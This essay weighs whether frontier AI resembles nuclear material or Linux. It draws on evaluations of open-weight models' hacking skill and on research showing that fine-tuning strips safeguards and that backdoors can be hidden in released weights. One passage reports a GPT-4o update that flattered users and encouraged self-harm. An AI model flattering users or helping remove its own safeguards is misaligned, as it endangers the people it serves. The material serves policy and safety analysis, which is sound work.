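# Is frontier AI more like nuclear technology or like open-source software?

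## What the two comparisons claim, and who makes them

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable AI models of the day. A company that has trained one can keep it on its own servers and sell access, or publish it as a file that anyone may download and run. Researchers, company heads and governments have argued since about 2023 over whether publishing these models is safe. Two comparisons keep coming up. Some people liken a published model to a nuclear weapon on open sale, and others liken it to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet.

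The best-known version of the nuclear comparison comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. At a conference in Toronto on 9 February 2024, he likened open-sourcing large models to "being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", a North American chain of electronics shops. *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reports the remark and his reason, which is that bad actors can fine-tune such models (train them a little further) for harmful purposes.

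Hinton's remark about buying a bomb in a shop combines three claims: large models can do enough damage to call for state control, anyone can obtain them, and turning them into weapons takes little skill. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true. Hinton has also compared a model's weights to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium needed to build a nuclear bomb.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, compared AI to Linux in a July 2024 essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. In his account, the big technology companies once each paid for their own closed version of Unix, an operating system from the 1970s. Linux displaced these versions, at first because it was free and any programmer could change it, and later because it had become more advanced and more secure. "I believe that AI will develop in a similar way," Zuckerberg wrote. He also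 wrote that open source would let society deploy the technology "more evenly and safely" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

Taken strictly, the two comparisons are compatible. Zuckerberg was mostly predicting which kind of product would win a market, and Hinton was warning about what a few of its users would do. An open model could become the standard that everybody builds on and also give a terrorist group a weapon. The two sides disagree about policy, because those who compare AI to nuclear technology conclude that model weights should be restricted, while those who compare it to open-source software conclude that they should be published.

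### Weights, open weights and open source

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to a prompt. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps them and lets outsiders use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface. The developer of a closed model can therefore monitor its use and cut off users after release, which isn't possible for copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers. Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down an account, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

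Hinton and Zuckerberg both used the term "open source" loosely. Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use, change and share. Hinton described the danger of bad actors fine-tuning a model, which requires the model's weights. The source code alone would be of little use to them.

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Anyone must also be free to use the system for any purpose. Llama, the family of models that Zuckerberg's 2024 essay promoted, did not meet this definition. Meta published the weights without the required information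 about the training data. Its licence also prohibited certain uses and required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission.

Meta's newer release, Muse Glimmer, fixes part of this. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that the small model, which came out in August 2026 and runs on a personal computer, has a licence that Meta describes as "permissive". But users still lack some of what went into making it, according to *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026). Programmers can change both Glimmer and Linux, but they can rebuild only Linux from scratch.

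### The people and companies on each side

The argument began among researchers but is now between companies. On 24 July 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". iPhone in Canada's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s First X Post Hits Hard on Open-Source AI* (2026) reports 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The letter revived the Linux comparison. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI*, Huang argued that Linux and the shared software the internet runs on had lowered costs, spread knowledge and helped America to lead in computing.

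OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed the letter when *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) covered it that day. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang's first-ever post on X is in defense of open access* later named OpenAI and Google among the signatories. Both companies keep their strongest models closed, so signing the letter evidently doesn't commit a company to publishing its best models.

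The table gives one dated position for each of the main voices, with the stake that each has in the outcome.

| Who | Date | Position | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | February 2024 | Regulators should stop the open release of large models | Left Google in 2023; sells no model |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | March 2023 | Signed an open letter for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments | Academic; sells no model |
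| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | March 2023 | Nobody should train very large models, open or closed | Works at a nonprofit |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | October 2026 | Favours more caution about open models than Huang does | Sells access to closed models |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | May 2023 | Signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war | Google sells access to closed models and gives away smaller open-weight ones |
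| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | 2026 | Likens limits on open models to resistance to the printing press | His start-up hopes to overtake the large labs |
| Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | August 2026 | American open models should be the best in the world | Meta trails its closed rivals |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | June 2023 | The law should put no barriers in the way of open-source AI | His firm invests in AI start-ups |
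| Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia | July 2026 | The world needs frontier models of both kinds | Nvidia sells the chips that both kinds run on |
| Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser | July 2026 | Signed the open-weights letter | Builds open-source software |

The cautious side agrees on less than the table might suggest. The 2023 statement that Hassabis, Hinton, Bengio and Amodei signed uses nuclear war as a measure of how bad things could get. It doesn't mention weights, so a person could sign it and still publish a model without contradicting it. Hinton refused to sign the pause letter that Bengio had signed. He told the Toronto audience that the economic incentives had grown too strong for anyone to slow AI down, so he asked for closed models and for a "huge effort" to keep the technology from bad actors. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable model to kill everyone no matter who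 holds it. If he is right, a closed model in a careful company's data centre is hardly safer than a published one.

Those on the open side differ in another way. Andreessen wants no legal barriers at all, while Huang has never called for all models to be open. "Proprietary versus open is not a thing," he told Nvidia's developer conference. "It's proprietary and open" (NVIDIA, *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*). He was frank about what Nvidia stood to gain, saying in an interview for Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), "Free AI should be great for chips." Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, reports that Huang left the company on 12 November 2026.

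Each side accuses the other of having a commercial motive. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who supports open models, has charged that companies that would rather not compete with open source are trying to persuade governments to require licences for large models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, includes the charge in a collection of quotations for and against openness. The charge fits Anthropic's and Google's market positions, but it does not fit Hinton, who has no model to protect and asks for tighter limits than either company does. On the open side, Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future likewise has no product to protect. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports Lane's view that Zuckerberg was right about open source, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone came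 to use AI systems of Meta's design. Commercial motive is a good reason to check the premises, but it cannot be the whole explanation when people without a product reach the same conclusion as people with one.

Some people accept both comparisons, each for a different set of models. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in a passage from the same CSET collection, grants that open-sourcing has brought large net benefits for most software, but argues that for some highly capable near-future models the risks may be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. Elizabeth Seger, who led that work, told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. On this view, the useful question is where to draw the line between the two sets, and neither comparison is enough to answer it.

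### How Zuckerberg's position moved

Meta has been the most prominent American publisher of open weights, though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has changed course more than once. The first Llama models came out in February 2023. Before Llama 2, Meta's leaders debated every week whether to open it, and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued hard for release until Zuckerberg agreed. LeCun gave this account in 2026 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, as recorded in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

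By July 2024 Zuckerberg was calling openness "necessary for a positive AI future", though he conceded on a podcast that year that a significant change in what AI could do might make release unsafe. He used that exception in his July 2025 post on "personal superintelligence", where he warned of novel safety concerns and said that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Griffin and Wagner write that over the following year the company formed a new research group and prioritized closed models that it could charge for.

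On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. In it, he calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, describes as the company's most advanced model on the market. Under Meta's new policy, its independent board approves the safety criteria for releases and reviews whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

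Safety concerns alone don't explain this sequence well. Zuckerberg's reason for caution in 2025 was that models were growing more powerful, and they continued to do so during the year Meta turned back towards publication. A small model for laptops would fit a cautious policy, and the board's review might count as one, but the promise to publish a version of the company's strongest product is harder to reconcile with the previous year's warning.

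Meta's market position explains more of Zuckerberg's support for open models. In 2024 he said that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for a company that sells access to models. By 2026 Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness was a way to stand out. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) says he began warning about concentrated power at almost exactly the time when Meta's own power stopped being the main concern, but it endorses nearly everything he says about open models. His record is relevant to whether Meta can be trusted to keep publishing its models, but not to whether AI resembles Linux.

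LeCun has been more consistent. He left Meta after short-term product goals took priority over its research laboratory and after talk of restricting what its scientists could publish. When an interviewer at VivaTech said that people no longer saw Meta as carrying the torch for openness, LeCun replied that it was "carrying the PyTorch", a pun on the programming library that Meta gave away years ago. He also said that labs that want limits, such as Anthropic, are "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". Anthropic says that it opposes a ban on open-weight models, but Techdirt argues that the company wants to ban everything that makes them good.

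At VivaTech, LeCun compared language models to the printing press, an older technology than Linux. He said that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisted the press, and that language models are the same kind of technology because they spread knowledge and do not generate it. Zuckerberg also favors openness, but his essay rests on the opposite belief, that advanced AI will contribute most through invention. If he is right, the printing press is a poor comparison, because a press cannot design anything.

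### What an analogy can do in an argument

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. The scholars often list differences between the two technologies: AI is a general-purpose technology developed by private companies, software is intangible and hard to monitor, and there is no global agreement on AI's risks like the one on nuclear risks that followed Hiroshima. Hatz's main finding is that the comparison is still useful, because many of its uses do not require the two technologies to be closely alike.

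The nuclear comparison can be useful even if model weights don't physically resemble uranium. One use is as a source of concepts. Cold War strategists described a balance in which each superpower could destroy the other. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from a bid for dominance because each can attack the infrastructure the other would need. Another use is as a warning. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance and refused. Some writers on AI conclude that no rival will accept a scheme that locks in one country's lead. The history also widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, since serious statesmen once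 considered giving up national control of the most powerful weapon in existence.

Hatz chose works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so scholars who think the comparison worthless were less likely to appear among the 43. Her finding shows what the analogy can do for people who find it helpful. We can't tell from her sample how often it misleads.

Copying a policy from one field to another requires a closer analogy than borrowing a concept or a warning does. The analogy supports the policy only if the feature that made the policy work is present in both fields. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can keep account of nuclear material because it is physical and detectable. Computer chips are also physical, and a few companies dominate their supply, so the nuclear analogy gives some support to a proposal to track chips, even though chips give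 off no radiation to detect. It gives much less support to a proposal to track published weights. Hatz notes, from work by Girish Sastry and colleagues, that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

The same test applies to the Linux comparison. On the usual account, open code made Linux more secure because outsiders could read it, find a flaw and submit a fix that every user could install. Huang says that openness protects AI in a similar way, since outside researchers can inspect a model, expose its weaknesses and build defences. The comparison supports publishing weights to the extent that people can find and fix faults in weights as they do in code.

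The test also rules out some popular objections. AI has many peaceful uses and a warhead has none, which is a reason not to treat every model as a warhead. But that difference is not a reason to reject a particular rule, such as one on guarding dangerous material, if the rule's success never depended on warheads having no peaceful uses.

Applying the test requires judging why a policy worked, and the evidence for that is thin. The world has had only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it with a different treaty, a limit that some of the historians in Hatz's review concede about their own method. Linux is also a single success, and it owed something to its price and timing as well as its openness.

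## Is a released model like nuclear material?

Hinton has a fuller version of his comparison than the remark about Radio Shack, and it rests on fissile material. Alabama has no atomic bomb, he argues, because enriched uranium and plutonium are so hard to make. As a set of premises, the argument goes like this:

1. Fissile material is what keeps most people from building a bomb. Designing one is much easier.
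2. For AI, the hard and expensive step is training.
3. A model's weights are the product of that step, so anyone who downloads them can skip it.
4. With a little cheap further training, a bad actor can put the weights to catastrophic use.

If all of this is true, a company that publishes the weights of a powerful model spreads a catastrophic capability.

Hinton was already making the point about cost in August 2024, in a talk at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. In *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*, Buntz (2024) reports that Hinton called publishing weights "crazy" because cyber criminals "grab those weights and fine-tune it". Training a large model can cost upwards of $100 million, Buntz notes, which is far more than most criminal gangs could pay. Hinton called the practice "crazy" again in an interview for the Nobel Prize's website, published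 as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. He also predicted that designing viruses like the one behind Covid will soon be relatively easy, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos".

### Making the material and copying it

History supports the claim that material is the obstacle to building a bomb. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, which designed American nuclear weapons, asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no knowledge of weapons to design a bomb from public sources alone. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, because it wanted to know how easily the next country could build nuclear weapons. The physicists chose the harder of the two basic designs, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. When they needed a test result, they described the test on paper and the laboratory's specialists worked out what would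 have happened. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory judged workable.

The experiment supports Hinton by elimination. The physicists did not have to obtain plutonium, so it tested only the difficulty of design. They also had help that a small country would not have had with their imaginary tests. But if two or three beginners can design a bomb in under three years, something other than design must explain why so few countries have one, and the obvious candidate is the material.

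Model weights, like fissile material, are expensive to make, but copying them costs almost nothing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. A reactor makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. A small 25-megawatt reactor would therefore need about 320 days at full power to make 8 kilograms, and engineers would then have to separate the plutonium from dangerously radioactive fuel. Anyone who gave that plutonium away would have to repeat the whole process to replace it.

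GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It has 744 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. At one byte per parameter, the file is 744 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second carries an eighth of a gigabyte each second, so the download takes about 100 minutes. Z.ai still has its own copy afterwards, and the licence permits the person who downloaded the model to pass it on, which takes another 100 minutes at the same speed.

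To run the model after downloading it, a user needs enough memory to hold its 744 gigabytes, many times what an ordinary computer has. Sivesind's claim that anyone can run it on consumer-grade hardware is therefore hard to believe. But a single server with eight large AI chips can hold it, and cloud companies rent such servers by the hour.

Easy copying strengthens Hinton's warning in one way, because nobody can recover every copy of a file as a government can recover stolen plutonium. It also makes the main tool of nuclear control useless. IAEA inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material so that they can detect shortfalls, but copying a model leaves nothing missing.

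### How quickly others catch up

Keeping weights secret helps only until somebody else trains and publishes an equally capable model. The open-weight lag measures how long that takes, from when a capability appears in the best closed model to when it appears in the best open-weight model.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as web attacks and cryptography. The easiest tasks suited a person with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest suited an expert with at least ten years' experience. In the second, models had to break into simulated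 computer networks. The main simulation, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has only a few simulated networks. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. An attempt at the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with either Claude model.

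The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills matched those of Opus 4.6. It rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. The lag evidently depends on the skill, so the lag in hacking is weak evidence of the lag in other areas, such as biology.

The gap between closed and open-weight models can also widen suddenly. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict when open-weight models would follow. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released that July, had not caught up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it failed to produce a complete exploit, a program that uses a flaw to take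 over its target, on any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models succeeded on 20 on average. On The Last Ones, a test that simulates a multi-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer in August. CAISI put it about four months behind the American frontier (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

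These delays are very short by nuclear standards. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, with the help of spies, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The cost of training keeps criminal gangs from building their own models, as Hinton says, but a well-funded company in another country can afford it and can supply every gang by publishing its weights. Secrecy therefore has to bind every company that can train a model that strong, including those in China.

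Tom Uren, writing in Lawfare in June 2026, called the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to focus on better computer security. The measurements support his view that bad actors will eventually get these capabilities, but a delay of a few months can still be useful. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The defenders' fixes before August left fewer vulnerabilities for users of GLM-5.3 to exploit.

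### What GLM-5.3 can do, and what has happened since

GLM-5.3 is the best available test of the claim that publishing a model's weights spreads a catastrophic capability. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skill. Anyone has been able to download them since then.

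Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic, and Blanco reports their figures. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On 100 tasks from another collection, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

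In a more realistic trial, a human expert worked with GLM-5.3 over a day, giving it less than an hour of attention in total. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker. GLM-5.3's safeguards also proved weak.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has a reason to make GLM-5.3 look alarming. But testers without that interest reached similar conclusions. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date. In tests by the security research firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled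 tests, researchers say* (2026), though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and author of the newsletter Interconnects, wrote on 6 October that there was little public evidence that much had changed outside the laboratory. Z.ai had published the weights more than a month earlier. In Blanco's summary, nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert also guessed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He expected more break-ins, but no sudden change in the level of danger.

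Later that month, companies disclosed a wave of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October", and reports of hacks increased. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) partly revised his view. He largely stood by what he had written but was "nervous about it", and he conceded that "fine" undersold the expense and hard work ahead for the software industry. He added that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since a criminal with a web page that steals files through Firefox still has to get people to visit it.

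The lack of a traced attack is weaker evidence than it may seem. Victims often can't tell which model an intruder used, or whether the intruder used one at all, and Blanco warns that attacks can go unattributed. "Black October" is also hard to interpret, since a disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first. But these doubts concern harm small enough for investigators to miss, whereas a terrorist's use of a nuclear bomb would be obvious without an investigation.

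The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed roughly 100,000 people by the end of 1945, many of them at once. The public record of GLM-5.3 contains no harm on that scale. The two also differ in who decides to cause harm. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that an American president alone can order a launch that might kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, whereas when the head of an AI company releases a model, any harm comes later, through people who misuse it. That delay leaves time to respond to some attacks, but nobody knows in advance who the attackers will be.

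Nuclear material and released models differ most in how people can defend against them. A city has no good protection against a nuclear explosion, and its people can't use plutonium to make their buildings safer. Software companies can fix a flaw and send the repair to millions of users, and they can use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated networks in AISI's tests had no defenders, so a good score doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. But some systems will stay exposed for a long time. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told Sivesind that owners of older security cameras and building controls patch them only sparsely.

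On this evidence, GLM-5.3 is a serious tool for crime, but its release is not catastrophic in the way a nuclear weapon is. Hinton's argument could still hold for a later model. His other example, an engineered virus, would fit the nuclear comparison much better than hacking, because it could kill on a similar scale and a vaccine takes far longer to distribute than a software patch.

### Whether chips are the better match

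Some people who find the nuclear comparison useful apply it to compute, the chips and computing time needed to train or run a model. They see compute as the scarce material that governments should control. One such plan in Hatz's review is Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that did not join.

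Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that AI and nuclear technology differ more than they resemble each other, but they accept that both depend on finite physical inputs, such as chips and uranium. By their account, the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Officials can also count chips. However, a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium itself, because it makes the valuable product and can be reused to make more.

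The comparison is weak in other ways. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so inspectors can watch for those two activities. Klyman and Piliero find no comparable way to separate civilian from dangerous AI development. A system that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and both uses would run on the same chips. A rule that stopped only dangerous training would need a way to distinguish it from ordinary commercial training.

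A limit on computing power also goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less. The IAEA can use its 8-kilogram figure for plutonium for decades because the amount needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics. On the same tasks in AISI's tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while Opus 4.5, a closed model only five months older, cost $12.50. Prices are only a rough guide to computing power, since companies set their own margins, but margins alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than forty times.

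GLM-5.3 may be another example. Z.ai said it built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from later stages of training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. If so, a limit that counted only the large initial training run would not have covered the step that made the model dangerous, and its expensive base had been free to download since June. The claim is uncertain because *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the new model has only 320 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as GLM-5.2, which is hard to reconcile with a shared base.

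Chip controls also come too late for any model that is already public. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Cutting off all new chip shipments to China would not affect a copy of GLM-5.2 on a server in Brazil.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, have each proposed an international body for AI modelled on the IAEA. Such a body would need something to inspect, most likely chips.

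Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes what this might involve for the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computation. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A joint office would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access to a site if the two didn't match. Daley thinks some of this is practical, because data centres and their power supplies are easy to see, and chips could use cryptography to prove how their owners had used them without revealing the details.

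Daley's main worry is that verification exposes secrets. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could have told an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also have spied. The two sides settled on a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. Daley expects this problem to be worse with AI. Records detailed enough to reassure a rival might also reveal how a laboratory trains its models, and better AI tools would let the rival learn more from the same records. If each side responds by hiding more, domestic opponents of the agreement can point to the remaining doubt and demand more access.

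There may be no agreement to verify in any case. Daley's scheme assumes that each country would rather have warning of the other's progress than try to keep its own progress secret. A country that expected a lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to sign.

Klyman and Piliero have broader objections to copying nuclear controls. They point to AI's general uses and to the number of private developers, spread over many firms and countries. In 2023 companies produced 51 notable machine learning models and governments produced two. Inspection is also harder if harm comes through users, as Gibbons argues. An inspector in a data centre might confirm that a training run followed the rules but learn nothing about how someone would use the model a year later. Under the agreement Daley describes, a company could declare its training run, pass every check and then publish the weights.

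Klyman and Piliero prefer agreements about behaviour. They cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union kept their navies but promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships. They also suggest holding each country responsible for what its companies do, as the Outer Space Treaty does. Holding countries responsible could affect a company such as Z.ai before it publishes a model. A promise between governments about their own conduct would do less, because Hinton worries about criminals and terrorists, who would not be bound by it.

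## Is a released model like Linux?

Zuckerberg and LeCun's case for open models has four premises:

1. Outsiders can inspect an open model, so they find its faults sooner.
2. When somebody finds a fault, developers can repair it for everyone.
3. Publishing a model adds little to what criminals and terrorists can already do, and it helps the people who defend against them.
4. Open models keep a few companies from controlling the information that everyone else depends on.

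The claims about inspection and repair depend on weights behaving like code, but the claims about harm and power could be true even if released models aren't like Linux.

### Inspecting a file of numbers

Programmers who read Linux's source code can sometimes see a mistake, but they miss many. In July 2026 the Linux project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, and AI tools probably found them, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). Anyone could have read that code earlier, but its openness still helped because anyone with a better tool could search it again.

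GLM-5.2's weights are 744 billion numbers, and a reader can't trace a mistake to any one of them. Researchers instead learn about a model by experiment. They run it, record the activity inside it, change some of the numbers or train it further, and watch what happens. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that several kinds of research on safety, security and the inner workings of models need the weights. With a closed model, the developer's safeguards can block an experiment, and the developer can retire the model before anyone has repeated the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

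Answering some questions also requires the training data, which most developers of open-weight models don't release. A researcher who wants to know whether a model picked up a bias from its data, or made it worse, has to compare the model with the data. A high test score is also hard to interpret if the test questions might have been in the training data.

Deliberate sabotage is even harder to find. Casper and colleagues warn that many parties may handle an open-weight model before it reaches a user, and that any of them could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. A reviewer can at least read the code that creates a backdoor in ordinary software, but a tester may have to find the right input by luck to discover one in a model's weights. Defenders of openness can fairly reply that a closed model might also contain a backdoor, and that outsiders would have even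 less chance of finding it. Publishing weights therefore helps inspection, but much less than publishing code does.

### Repairing a model that other people hold

Linux has a routine for getting an outsider's fix to every user, and open-weight models have no equivalent. An outsider can retrain a copy of a model to correct a fault, but the improvement stays in that copy unless the developer finds a way to merge it, and methods for merging models are still a subject of research.

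A more serious difference is that a flaw in a released model can endanger people other than its users. Linux users want security holes fixed because the holes put them at risk, but someone running a model that will help make a poison may have downloaded it for that reason.

Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had turned out to have a similar problem, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it couldn't have made people delete the copies they already had.

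A developer also can't rely on the safeguards trained into a released model, because people can remove them cheaply. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build more lasting protection by leaving dangerous material out of training altogether. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents about biological threats, and in one version a small AI classifier then decided which flagged documents were harmless enough to keep. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The stricter version, without the classifier, removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

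The filtered models matched an unfiltered one on general knowledge. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on text related to biological threats, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. This is the best evidence that a developer can publish a model and keep some control over what it does. But the models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what a weapon-maker needs. A filtered model could still use dangerous text that somebody gave it, and no defence in the study withstood a combination of attacks.

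But Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective when researchers applied it to gpt-oss. It is hard to tell why, since developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. Filtering may also be poorly suited to preventing hacking, because attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge.

A model that lacks information about a subject isn't guaranteed to resist tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines resistance as the number of further training steps an attacker needs to reduce the model's average error on the attacker's material to a chosen level. Such a model could still need few steps if it learns fast.

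Protections added after the main training do worse. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. They counted an attack as successful only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability, since a harmful model is of little use if it is no longer capable. Every model, including five with extra defences, failed against at least one kind of tampering. They tested trained refusals but not filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues had already shown to have gaps of its own, so no current method withstands all tampering.

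### How much harm a release adds

Removable safeguards matter less if a criminal could get the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what closed models, the internet and other existing tools already allow. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it. Here they are for one case in biology, a beginner who wants to make a dangerous virus:

1. Name the threat. The attacker is one person with little laboratory training, who has far less money and equipment than a state.
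2. Estimate the risk without open models. This person already has the internet, textbooks and closed models.
3. List the existing defences. Companies that sell DNA can screen orders, closed models can refuse to help, and laboratory work is difficult.
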